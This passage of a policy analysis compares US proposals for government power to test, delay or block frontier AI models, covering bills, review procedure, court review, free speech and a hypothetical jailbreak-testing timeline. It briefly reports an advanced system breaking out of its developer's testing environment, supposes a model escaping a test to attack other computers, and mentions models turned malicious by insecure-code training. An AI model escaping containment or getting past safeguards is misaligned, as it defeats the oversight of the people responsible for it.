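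None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that by September the FRONTIER Act had gone no further than referral to two committees. The Great American AI Act was published only as a draft. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

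### How the proposals compare

OpenAI's federal framework has the narrowest remedy, because it would require testing but leave the decision to deploy to the developer. Officials could still publish a bad result or warn the public.

Third Way's proposal is at the broad end, with an approval step for every frontier model. It doesn't list specific risks, and an evaluator would instead ask whether the model is safe to release. A refusal would be time-limited and as reversible as possible. Third Way admits that giving this decision to the executive branch could invite more political interference of the kind it saw in the Fable 5 case.

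ARI would let named senior officials stop a model with an emergency order that lapses after 72 hours unless they ask a court to extend it. The order would remain in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. Seventy-two hours is the shortest initial limit in any of the proposals. ARI would also require developers to include stopping conditions in their own safety frameworks, and says they should halt development or deployment until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is resolved. A long technical disagreement could therefore hold up a model for much longer than 72 hours.

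| Proposal | Risks covered | Developers covered | Power over a model | Duration | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hacking, biology, loss of control, automated research | Over 10^25 operations, plus large AI revenue or spending | Fine developer; bar further deployments; in extreme cases, restrict existing models | Until developer corrects the violation | Developer and independent evaluator; perhaps government later |
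| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk by one of three routes | Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Restrict or suspend development, release or internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Developers; licensed verifiers for the largest |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Broad list, including civil liberties and competition | Over 10^26 operations | Bar deployment if developer refuses testing | Until developer takes part | Energy Department |
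| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents that have already happened | Computing cost over $100 million; at least $500 million in revenue from the technology | Anything from suspending an account to full shutdown | No limit stated | No testing before release |
| ARI | Weapons, hacking, automated research, manipulation, loss of control | Over 10^26 operations and at least $100 million a year on training | Halt development or use; recall | 72 hours unless officials go to court | Government; verifiers later |
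| Third Way | Any catastrophic harm | Any developer releasing a frontier model | Refuse release | Limited, length unspecified | CAISI or licensed verifiers |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies to more developers than its main duties do. Only the very largest companies must hire a verifier, but the Secretary can issue an order against a start-up if it has trained a large enough model. That is sensible for an emergency, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. However, the start-up would have no verifier's report to offer in its defence.

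### Do review powers expand?

Opponents of any approval step expect officials to keep finding new uses for it. David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Kahn's reply addresses the fear that regulation would ruin the industry, but a review power could still grow while the industry prospered.

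The history of American regulators gives the opponents some support. Congress widened the FDA's review from safety to effectiveness, and in 2018 it extended the foreign investment committee's authority to some minority stakes and to property near military sites. But officials loosened encryption controls over time.

Some of the AI proposals would be easier to expand than to shrink. ARI's regulator could add new types of risk but never remove one of the original five, and each new set of standards would have to be at least as protective as the last. Amodei advocates a limit of four risks, but he writes that much more aggressive measures may be needed, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI comes to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material. His proposal therefore can't give opponents much reassurance that the limit would last.

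A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless Congress renews it, would give opponents a better guarantee. ARI proposes one after nine years, which is a long time in an industry where Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026. A three-year limit would force Congress to reconsider the power while people still remembered why it had been created. A deadlocked Congress might let a useful power expire, but it could reduce that risk by scheduling a required vote well before the expiry date.

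Even if legislators don't create a power to block models, officials may use existing powers to restrict them. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under export-control powers that weren't designed for blocking AI models. A new statute would probably expand the government's power if it left those older powers in place, but could reduce that power if it replaced them.

### Dangers outside the list

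Developers know what to test for when the list of risks is short, but a short list may leave out the next serious danger. Existing lists already differ. ARI's includes large-scale manipulation of the public, while Anthropic's doesn't. The FRONTIER Act would cover fraud by an unsupervised model if it caused enough damage, but probably not a foreign influence campaign, because swinging an election doesn't directly kill people or destroy property.

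Drafters could add a general clause for "other serious risks", but that would undo most of the narrowing. Such a clause is what makes the foreign investment committee's standard so hard to predict. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it describes the result, such as mass casualties, and leaves open much of how a model might cause it. The law would then cover new methods of attack that no one had thought of when Congress passed it.

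Congress could let the agency add dangers that the definition doesn't cover, with each addition expiring after six months unless Congress voted to keep it. Officials could respond quickly, and companies would know that any lasting change needed the approval of elected politicians.

### Models used inside companies

A power to block public release does not cover models that a developer keeps internal. When Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, introduced the bill, she pointed to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

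The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint explicitly cover internal use. Anthropic's framework requires companies to report on internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones, but doesn't specify whether a ban on deployment would stop employees from using them. The AI Kill Switch Act is also unclear about internal use, because it defines a covered company as one that offers the technology to others. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so a company whose model escaped from a test and attacked someone else's computers could argue that the incident didn't count.

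Controlling a company's internal use of a model is more intrusive than blocking its release. Anyone can see whether a company still sells a model, but inspectors would need access to the company's computers to know whether engineers were still running it. A complete ban on internal use could also prevent the company from fixing the problem, since its safety team needs to run the model to study it. Any order should therefore let a small team keep working on the model in a secure environment. The FRONTIER Act allows but doesn't require this exception, since an order can depend on who is using a model and why.

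### Rules drafted by developers

Anthropic helped make the case for regulating its own industry, so its motives are an obvious target. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published the same day as Amodei's essay, predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to protect its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, comparing Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so costly that makers of cheap generics can't enter the market.

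The size thresholds would partly limit the power to block a model, because they would exempt most start-ups. Anthropic's compute threshold is lower than the one in most American bills, so it would also cover more of Anthropic's own models.

The thresholds don't help large developers of open-weight models, such as Meta and Nvidia. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would take a model's safeguards into account, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. An open model would therefore be more likely to fail than an equally capable closed one. The open model would in fact be more dangerous, but this difference in treatment also favours Anthropic's business.

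The AI Kill Switch Act could be even harder on open models, since no company can shut down copies on other people's computers. When updating the bill's definitions, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider how a developer distributes its model, and could use that to exempt open models. Otherwise the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on releasing the largest ones.

A self-interested author can still propose a good rule, but lawmakers should check whether each provision favors those who drafted it. They could start by asking open-weight developers which safeguards they could realistically maintain, and by letting those developers pass review in other ways, such as removing dangerous biological data before training.

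### Is voluntary testing enough?

Ball and Frazier instead propose a voluntary test of two or three weeks, which would give the government no power to block a model. This avoids most of the drafting problems above, and the government could begin testing without waiting for Congress. The idea has already been partly tried, since most major American developers let CAISI test their models. Companies have reasons to take part, because government testers have classified knowledge that companies lack, and a company that refused would look reckless if its model later caused harm.

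Voluntary testing is weakest when a company and the government disagree. A developer that expects a delay to lose it hundreds of millions of dollars has the strongest reason to withdraw when testers find something alarming.

OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 is weak evidence that developers will hold back a model when asked, because the government had just restricted Anthropic's. A voluntary system backed by unwritten threats can be harder on developers than a narrow law, because under a law they at least know what the government may not do.

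Voluntary testing is a good way to learn about most models and may be all they need, but it can't stop the rare developer that refuses to delay a dangerous release. A narrow emergency power would let the government block that release without requiring approval for every model. The FRONTIER Act attempts roughly this. The two would work well together if officials couldn't use the emergency power to punish a company for declining a voluntary test.

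### Which limits would last

Limits on the remedy should hold up best as models improve, because a requirement to use the mildest restriction that removes the danger makes as much sense for a model ten times as capable as today's. Limits on duration should also hold up, though a fixed number of days will burden developers more if they replace their models more quickly. A 45-day order takes up three-eighths of a 120-day lead over competitors but three-quarters of a 60-day lead. Congress might eventually want to shorten the period, but the limit would still protect developers until then.

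A power to block models based on a fixed threshold of harm would gradually broaden. As companies let AI agents run more of their operations, more models will carry a foreseeable chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could then restrict nearly any frontier model without a change in the law. Requiring a substantial likelihood of harm, instead of a "material" risk, would slow this expansion. A list of named risks, by contrast, would not cover new dangers as they appeared, so it would occasionally need prompt amendment.

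The thresholds that determine which developers are covered would need the most frequent changes. Revenue and spending thresholds can last for several years if they rise with inflation, as Anthropic proposes for its revenue threshold. Compute thresholds go out of date much faster, and the FRONTIER Act lets officials only raise them. This protects companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, but it means only Congress can lower them. A better rule would let the agency move the compute threshold in either direction within limits set by Congress, perhaps down to 10^24 operations, and keep the spending threshold to protect small companies.

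## What procedure would tie a decision to technical facts?

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it accepted that the government should be able to block a dangerous model but objected to how officials had acted. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and wrote that the government's directive did not live up to those principles. The Cato Institute quoted the statement with approval and urged Congress to pass a framework for governing AI.

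For the review process to be transparent, the law would have to require the agency to publish its rules and decisions. To make the process fair, the agency would also have to show the developer the evidence, let the developer reply, and hold equally capable models to the same standard. The rules would have to be clear enough for a developer to apply them to its own model before submitting it. Grounding a decision in technical facts is the hardest part, because officials would have to rely on test results in a written record, and a judge would need the power to overturn a decision that the results didn't support.

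The June directive fell well short of this. According to Anthropic, officials gave only verbal evidence of one jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

The process also needs a statute. Heath expects that courts would immediately stop a compulsory permit system with no plausible basis in law. Congress has begun to draft a statute. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block models, a duty of care for AI companies, and a clause overriding state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, sets out a detailed procedure.

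### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She proposes judging any system by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it.

| Question | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Public categories of capability, a stated standard of evidence, and a result that developers can predict before training ends |
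| How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, then release by default |
| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | Published criteria, so that researchers, small firms and civil society groups aren't shut out |
| What can a developer do if it believes a determination is wrong? | A written explanation, a stated way out of the restriction, and an appeal to another authority |
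| What will the public be told, and when? | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction |

De Mooy would also require an agency to notify an inspector general or Congress when it fails to report. Repeated failures would send the whole system back to Congress for renewal.

The five questions are a good test of whether rules exist, but a government could answer all of them and still use a poor release standard. Developers would then know how officials reach decisions, but the standard could still lead to bad ones.

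### From the standard to the decision

The agency would start by setting a release standard, before any developer submits a model. It would publish a proposal, take comments and explain its final choice. The standard would have to specify the tests, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the level of confidence required. A small developer could then object to a bad test as easily as OpenAI could, and a court could later check the agency's replies.

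The FRONTIER Act ties a decision to technical facts only weakly. The Secretary of Commerce must apply any published methods that bear on the danger before making the finding needed for a final order. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and the Secretary has less to prove if none are published.

The developer's filing should start the review clock. A statute could give the agency three working days to list anything missing, and treat the filing as complete if the agency doesn't reply by then. After that, the clock should pause only while the agency waits for specific information from the developer, and for no more than about ten days in total. The law should also bar officials from asking a developer to withdraw and refile, a request the foreign investment committee often uses to get more time.

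The people who run the tests shouldn't make the decision. CAISI or a federally funded laboratory could do the testing and report inconclusive results as well as clear ones. The NSA could add classified tests, but another body should confirm its findings because the NSA also wants frontier models for its own work.

The developer should see the full record and have a few days to answer before the agency decides. This would catch ordinary mistakes, such as a scoring error or a test of the wrong version. In June, it would also have made both sides deal early with Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same flaws.

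De Mooy would limit the agency to a closed list of outcomes. It could allow the release, allow it with conditions, limit deployment, delay it for a fixed time to get more evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. Each condition should also address a danger that the tests found. Otherwise officials could approve a harmless model on condition that the company did them an unrelated favour.

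In its reasons, the agency should compare each result with the published standard and explain what would change the decision. The FRONTIER Act does the second of these well by requiring an emergency order to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger.

### Release or hold at the deadline?

De Mooy would let the developer release the model if the agency has not decided by the deadline. Officials who still wanted to block the release would have to invoke a defined legal power and give their reasons.

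The agency controls how fast it works, so it makes sense for the agency to bear the consequences of being late. If the default were to hold the model, an official could block it by doing nothing, and the developer would have no decision to appeal. The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the US House of Representatives, instead treats silence as a refusal. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can still go to court, but the Secretary never has to explain the refusal.

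Supporters of a hold can reply that the models taking longest to test may also be the most dangerous. A developer might answer questions slowly until the time runs out. Some mistaken releases cannot be reversed.

The greater the possible harm, the smaller the chance of preventing it needed to justify a hold. At the illustrative $10 million a day used earlier, holding a model for another 30 days costs $300 million. To be worthwhile, the hold would need at least a 30% chance of preventing a $1 billion cyberattack, but only a 0.03% chance of preventing a $1 trillion pandemic. This is a reason for more caution about biology, but nobody can distinguish a 0.03% chance from zero, so officials could use the same reasoning to hold any model indefinitely.

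Release is the better default for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the government can still restrict it afterwards. Pausing the review period while the agency waits for information from the developer would deal with stalling. For an open-weight model, a further hold of perhaps 15 days makes sense, and the agency would have to persuade a court to extend it.

### How courts check the facts

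A developer could first appeal to another agency, as De Mooy suggests. That should be quicker than a lawsuit, but only a court is independent of the president.

Federal courts can usually overturn an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the government could restrict dangerous AI, explain the test that the Supreme Court set out in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. An agency fails it by:

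- relying on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider;
- ignoring an important part of the problem;
- giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence;
- reaching a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise.

Judges check whether the agency's explanation fits the record, without rerunning the tests. Suppose an agency blocked a model because of what it did when jailbroken, although the agency's own tests showed that three models already on sale would do the same thing without a jailbreak. If the agency never addressed those results, it would probably lose in court. It would have a much better chance if it explained why the jailbreak might expose stronger abilities, even if the judge had doubts.

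Anthropic might not have had this protection in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from this kind of review. The government hasn't publicly identified the law it used, but if it used that Act, Anthropic would mainly have had to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The FRONTIER Act would allow ordinary review of final orders.

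Courts also decide whether an agency had the power to act. For 40 years, they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. That could matter for export controls. The Cato Institute quotes two lawyers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who think lawmakers designed these controls for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, which doesn't describe an AI service well.

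Congress can still leave technical choices to an agency. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may give an agency discretion, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A law requiring the Commerce Department to set the level of hacking ability at which a model needs safeguards would therefore be fairly safe in court. A ban on "unsafe" models that left the department to work out what Congress meant would be riskier.

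The major questions doctrine is another reason Congress should state explicitly that the agency may delay or restrict a release, including a release of open weights. The doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on it to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to government approval of AI models, and they find no existing agency with the necessary authority.

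### The free-speech objection

Even a clear statute must respect the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech or publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as the encryption controls it fought in the 1990s, because programmers use software to share ideas and knowledge. It accepts that cyber risks may justify limited rules if they are rational and evenhanded.

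Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms for training and running models, since engineers write and discuss them like other text. They think it probably doesn't cover a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because these instruct a machine and people don't use them to communicate. They expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help. The Supreme Court hasn't settled any of these points.

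If the First Amendment applies, the justification the government needs will depend largely on whether the reviewer is judging a model's capabilities or the content of its output. A test of whether a model can break into a network concerns conduct, so the government would need only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. A test of whether a model will produce instructions for making a pathogen looks more like a rule about content, which would require a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet even this stricter standard. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban groups from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations.

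Courts also allow some licensing of speech if it comes with clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden of proof on the government. In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. That rule is close to De Mooy's default, so a law that allowed models to be released at the deadline would be easier to defend than one that held them back.

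Safety testing could still affect speech indirectly. Mark and Scher describe research in which training models to write insecure code also made them more malicious on unrelated subjects. Training a model to pass a safety test could likewise change its answers on other subjects. The Center for American Progress worries that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. A statute can't prevent every side effect of training, but it can forbid reviewers from considering lawful opinions in a model's answers.

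### Classified evidence

Some evidence will have to stay secret, but a developer can't answer evidence it never sees. The main precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS*. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site, and in 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court didn't require the government to share the classified evidence, and it didn't decide whether the president was right about the danger.

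Ralls already owned the projects, so it had property to lose. A developer whose model is on sale is in a similar position, but one still waiting to release a model may have a weaker claim. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Congress could give every developer that files a model the right to see the evidence.

The FRONTIER Act gives developers more access to evidence than *Ralls* requires. In a hearing, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material. A Secretary protecting a sensitive source might refuse to comply or leave out the best evidence.

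A more workable rule would let the developer's lawyers and engineers see the classified evidence if they have security clearances. The developer would also get an unclassified summary detailed enough to respond to, and the judge would see everything. Sometimes the court won't need the classified evidence. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, without relying on the classified material the government had filed.

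### Emergency orders and Congress

A 30-day review is too slow if attackers are already using a model. The FRONTIER Act therefore lets the Secretary issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. A developer that requests a hearing on the first day can therefore reduce the maximum to about 38 days. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

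These are useful protections, but the Secretary chooses the hearing officer, and 30 days is a long time to wait for a ruling on the government's claims. ARI's proposed 72-hour limit would force officials to do the basic checks right away. In a case like Fable 5, they could repeat the jailbreak and try the same task on other models within that time. Officials who needed longer would have to show a judge what they had found.

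The bill gives Congress more information than it gives the public. The Secretary must send the relevant committees each order within three days, with any secret details in a classified annex, and report on the use of the power at least twice a year. But the Secretary must publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. If a provisional order lapsed, the public might learn of it only from the developer.

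The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also be able to override a restriction, regardless of the legal power officials used to impose it. That would be difficult in practice because, since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress has needed a new law to cancel an executive decision of this kind, and the president can veto it. Congress would have more control if long restrictions expired unless it voted to extend them.

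### Updating the tests

Ordinary rulemaking is slow compared with progress in AI. Mark and Scher explain that the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 to review the final version. Together these stages can take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency spends writing. In that time, the length of hacking task that models can manage would roughly triple at the pace Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February.

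Congress can shorten the process by exempting an agency from the budget office's review. Mark and Scher point out that it can do this explicitly or by setting a deadline too short for the review. The FRONTIER Act may do the latter by giving officials 180 days to write their first rules, though an explicit exemption would avoid a dispute over whether the review is required.

Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, but this is a risky way to make routine updates. A court blocked the federal mask mandate for public transport partly because officials had used the exception improperly.

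The statute should contain what changes slowly, such as the types of harm, the deadlines and the developer's rights. The agency could set the release standard by rule and keep the tests in a technical annex, which it could revise after a 30-day comment period. A revision should normally apply only to models that haven't started training.

### One model, two results

Suppose Congress has passed such a law, with a 30-day deadline and release as the default. The agency's published standard for hacking starts with a capability test. Testers switch off the model's safeguards and give it ten attempts to take over a test network. If the model succeeds fewer than twice, the developer can release it.

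If a model succeeds more often, testers must have 95% confidence that its safeguards fail on less than 1% of forbidden requests. Experts must also spend 400 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a method that gets a wide range of forbidden help from the model. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, which works only in particular circumstances, so a standard that required this would block nearly every model it covered.

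In a hypothetical case, a company submits a model called Heron for review on 1 May 2028. The company and the agency agreed on the test plan in March, while Heron was still in training.

| Date | If Heron passes | If a safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Agency accepts the filing as complete | Same |
| 5 May | Heron takes over the network in 7 of 10 attempts, so it needs safeguards | Same |
| 16 May | Attack on the safeguards continues | Testers find a universal jailbreak, which works on 41 of 50 forbidden requests |
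| 19 May | Attack ends with two narrow jailbreaks; none of 300 forbidden requests gets through | Testers compare jailbroken Heron with the best model on sale: it completes 16 of 20 hacking tasks, and the rival completes 1 |
| 22 May | Company gets the record and corrects a scoring error | Company gets the record and proposes a fix |
| 26 May | Agency lets the release proceed | Agency allows release to vetted partners and delays public release by up to 21 days |
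| 5 June | Heron is already on sale | Company submits a new classifier; testers start another 400-hour attack |
| 12 June | | Testers have found no universal jailbreak; 1 of 480 new requests gets through |
| 14 June | | Agency lets the public release proceed |

If the safeguard works, the company can release Heron five days before the deadline. A failed safeguard means losing another 19 days of public sales, or up to $190 million at the earlier illustrative rate, minus whatever the partners pay.

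The retest shows why the standard has to set the statistical rules in advance. One of the 300 planned requests got through, so the upper bound on the failure rate was about 1.6%, which was too high. The standard allowed one extension of 180 requests. None of those got through, which brought the usual bound to just under 1%. But allowing the extension makes the test slightly easier to pass, since safeguards with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%. If testers could decide on extensions during the test, they could keep going until they got the result they wanted.

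The comparison with the rival model also affects the decision. If the rival had completed 15 of the 20 tasks, the agency would have had to explain why only Heron should wait, and a court could have overturned a decision that ignored the result. If the agency had not decided by 31 May, the company could have released Heron that day.

### Missing science and political pressure

The example works neatly because the invented standard includes a good reason to treat a 1% failure rate as safe enough. Nobody has such a reason yet. Public comments may show that experts disagree about the number, but the agency can't determine from the comments who is right.

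In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told courts to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency that admits its uncertainty and explains its choice may therefore win in court even if the choice later turns out to be wrong. The procedure would still help, because the agency would have to publish its assumptions and other researchers could test them.

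Political pressure is harder to deal with because officials can apply it outside the procedure. EFF describes how the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use models for autonomous killing or spying on Americans. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions. But officials often don't need a formal sanction. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the company agreed, so there was no order for a court to review.

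A statute could require officials to put every such request in writing and send a copy to Congress within a few days. Officials would then find it harder to deny making one. But a company that feared retaliation would still have good reason to comply, and an official who wanted to avoid the rule could make the request by phone.
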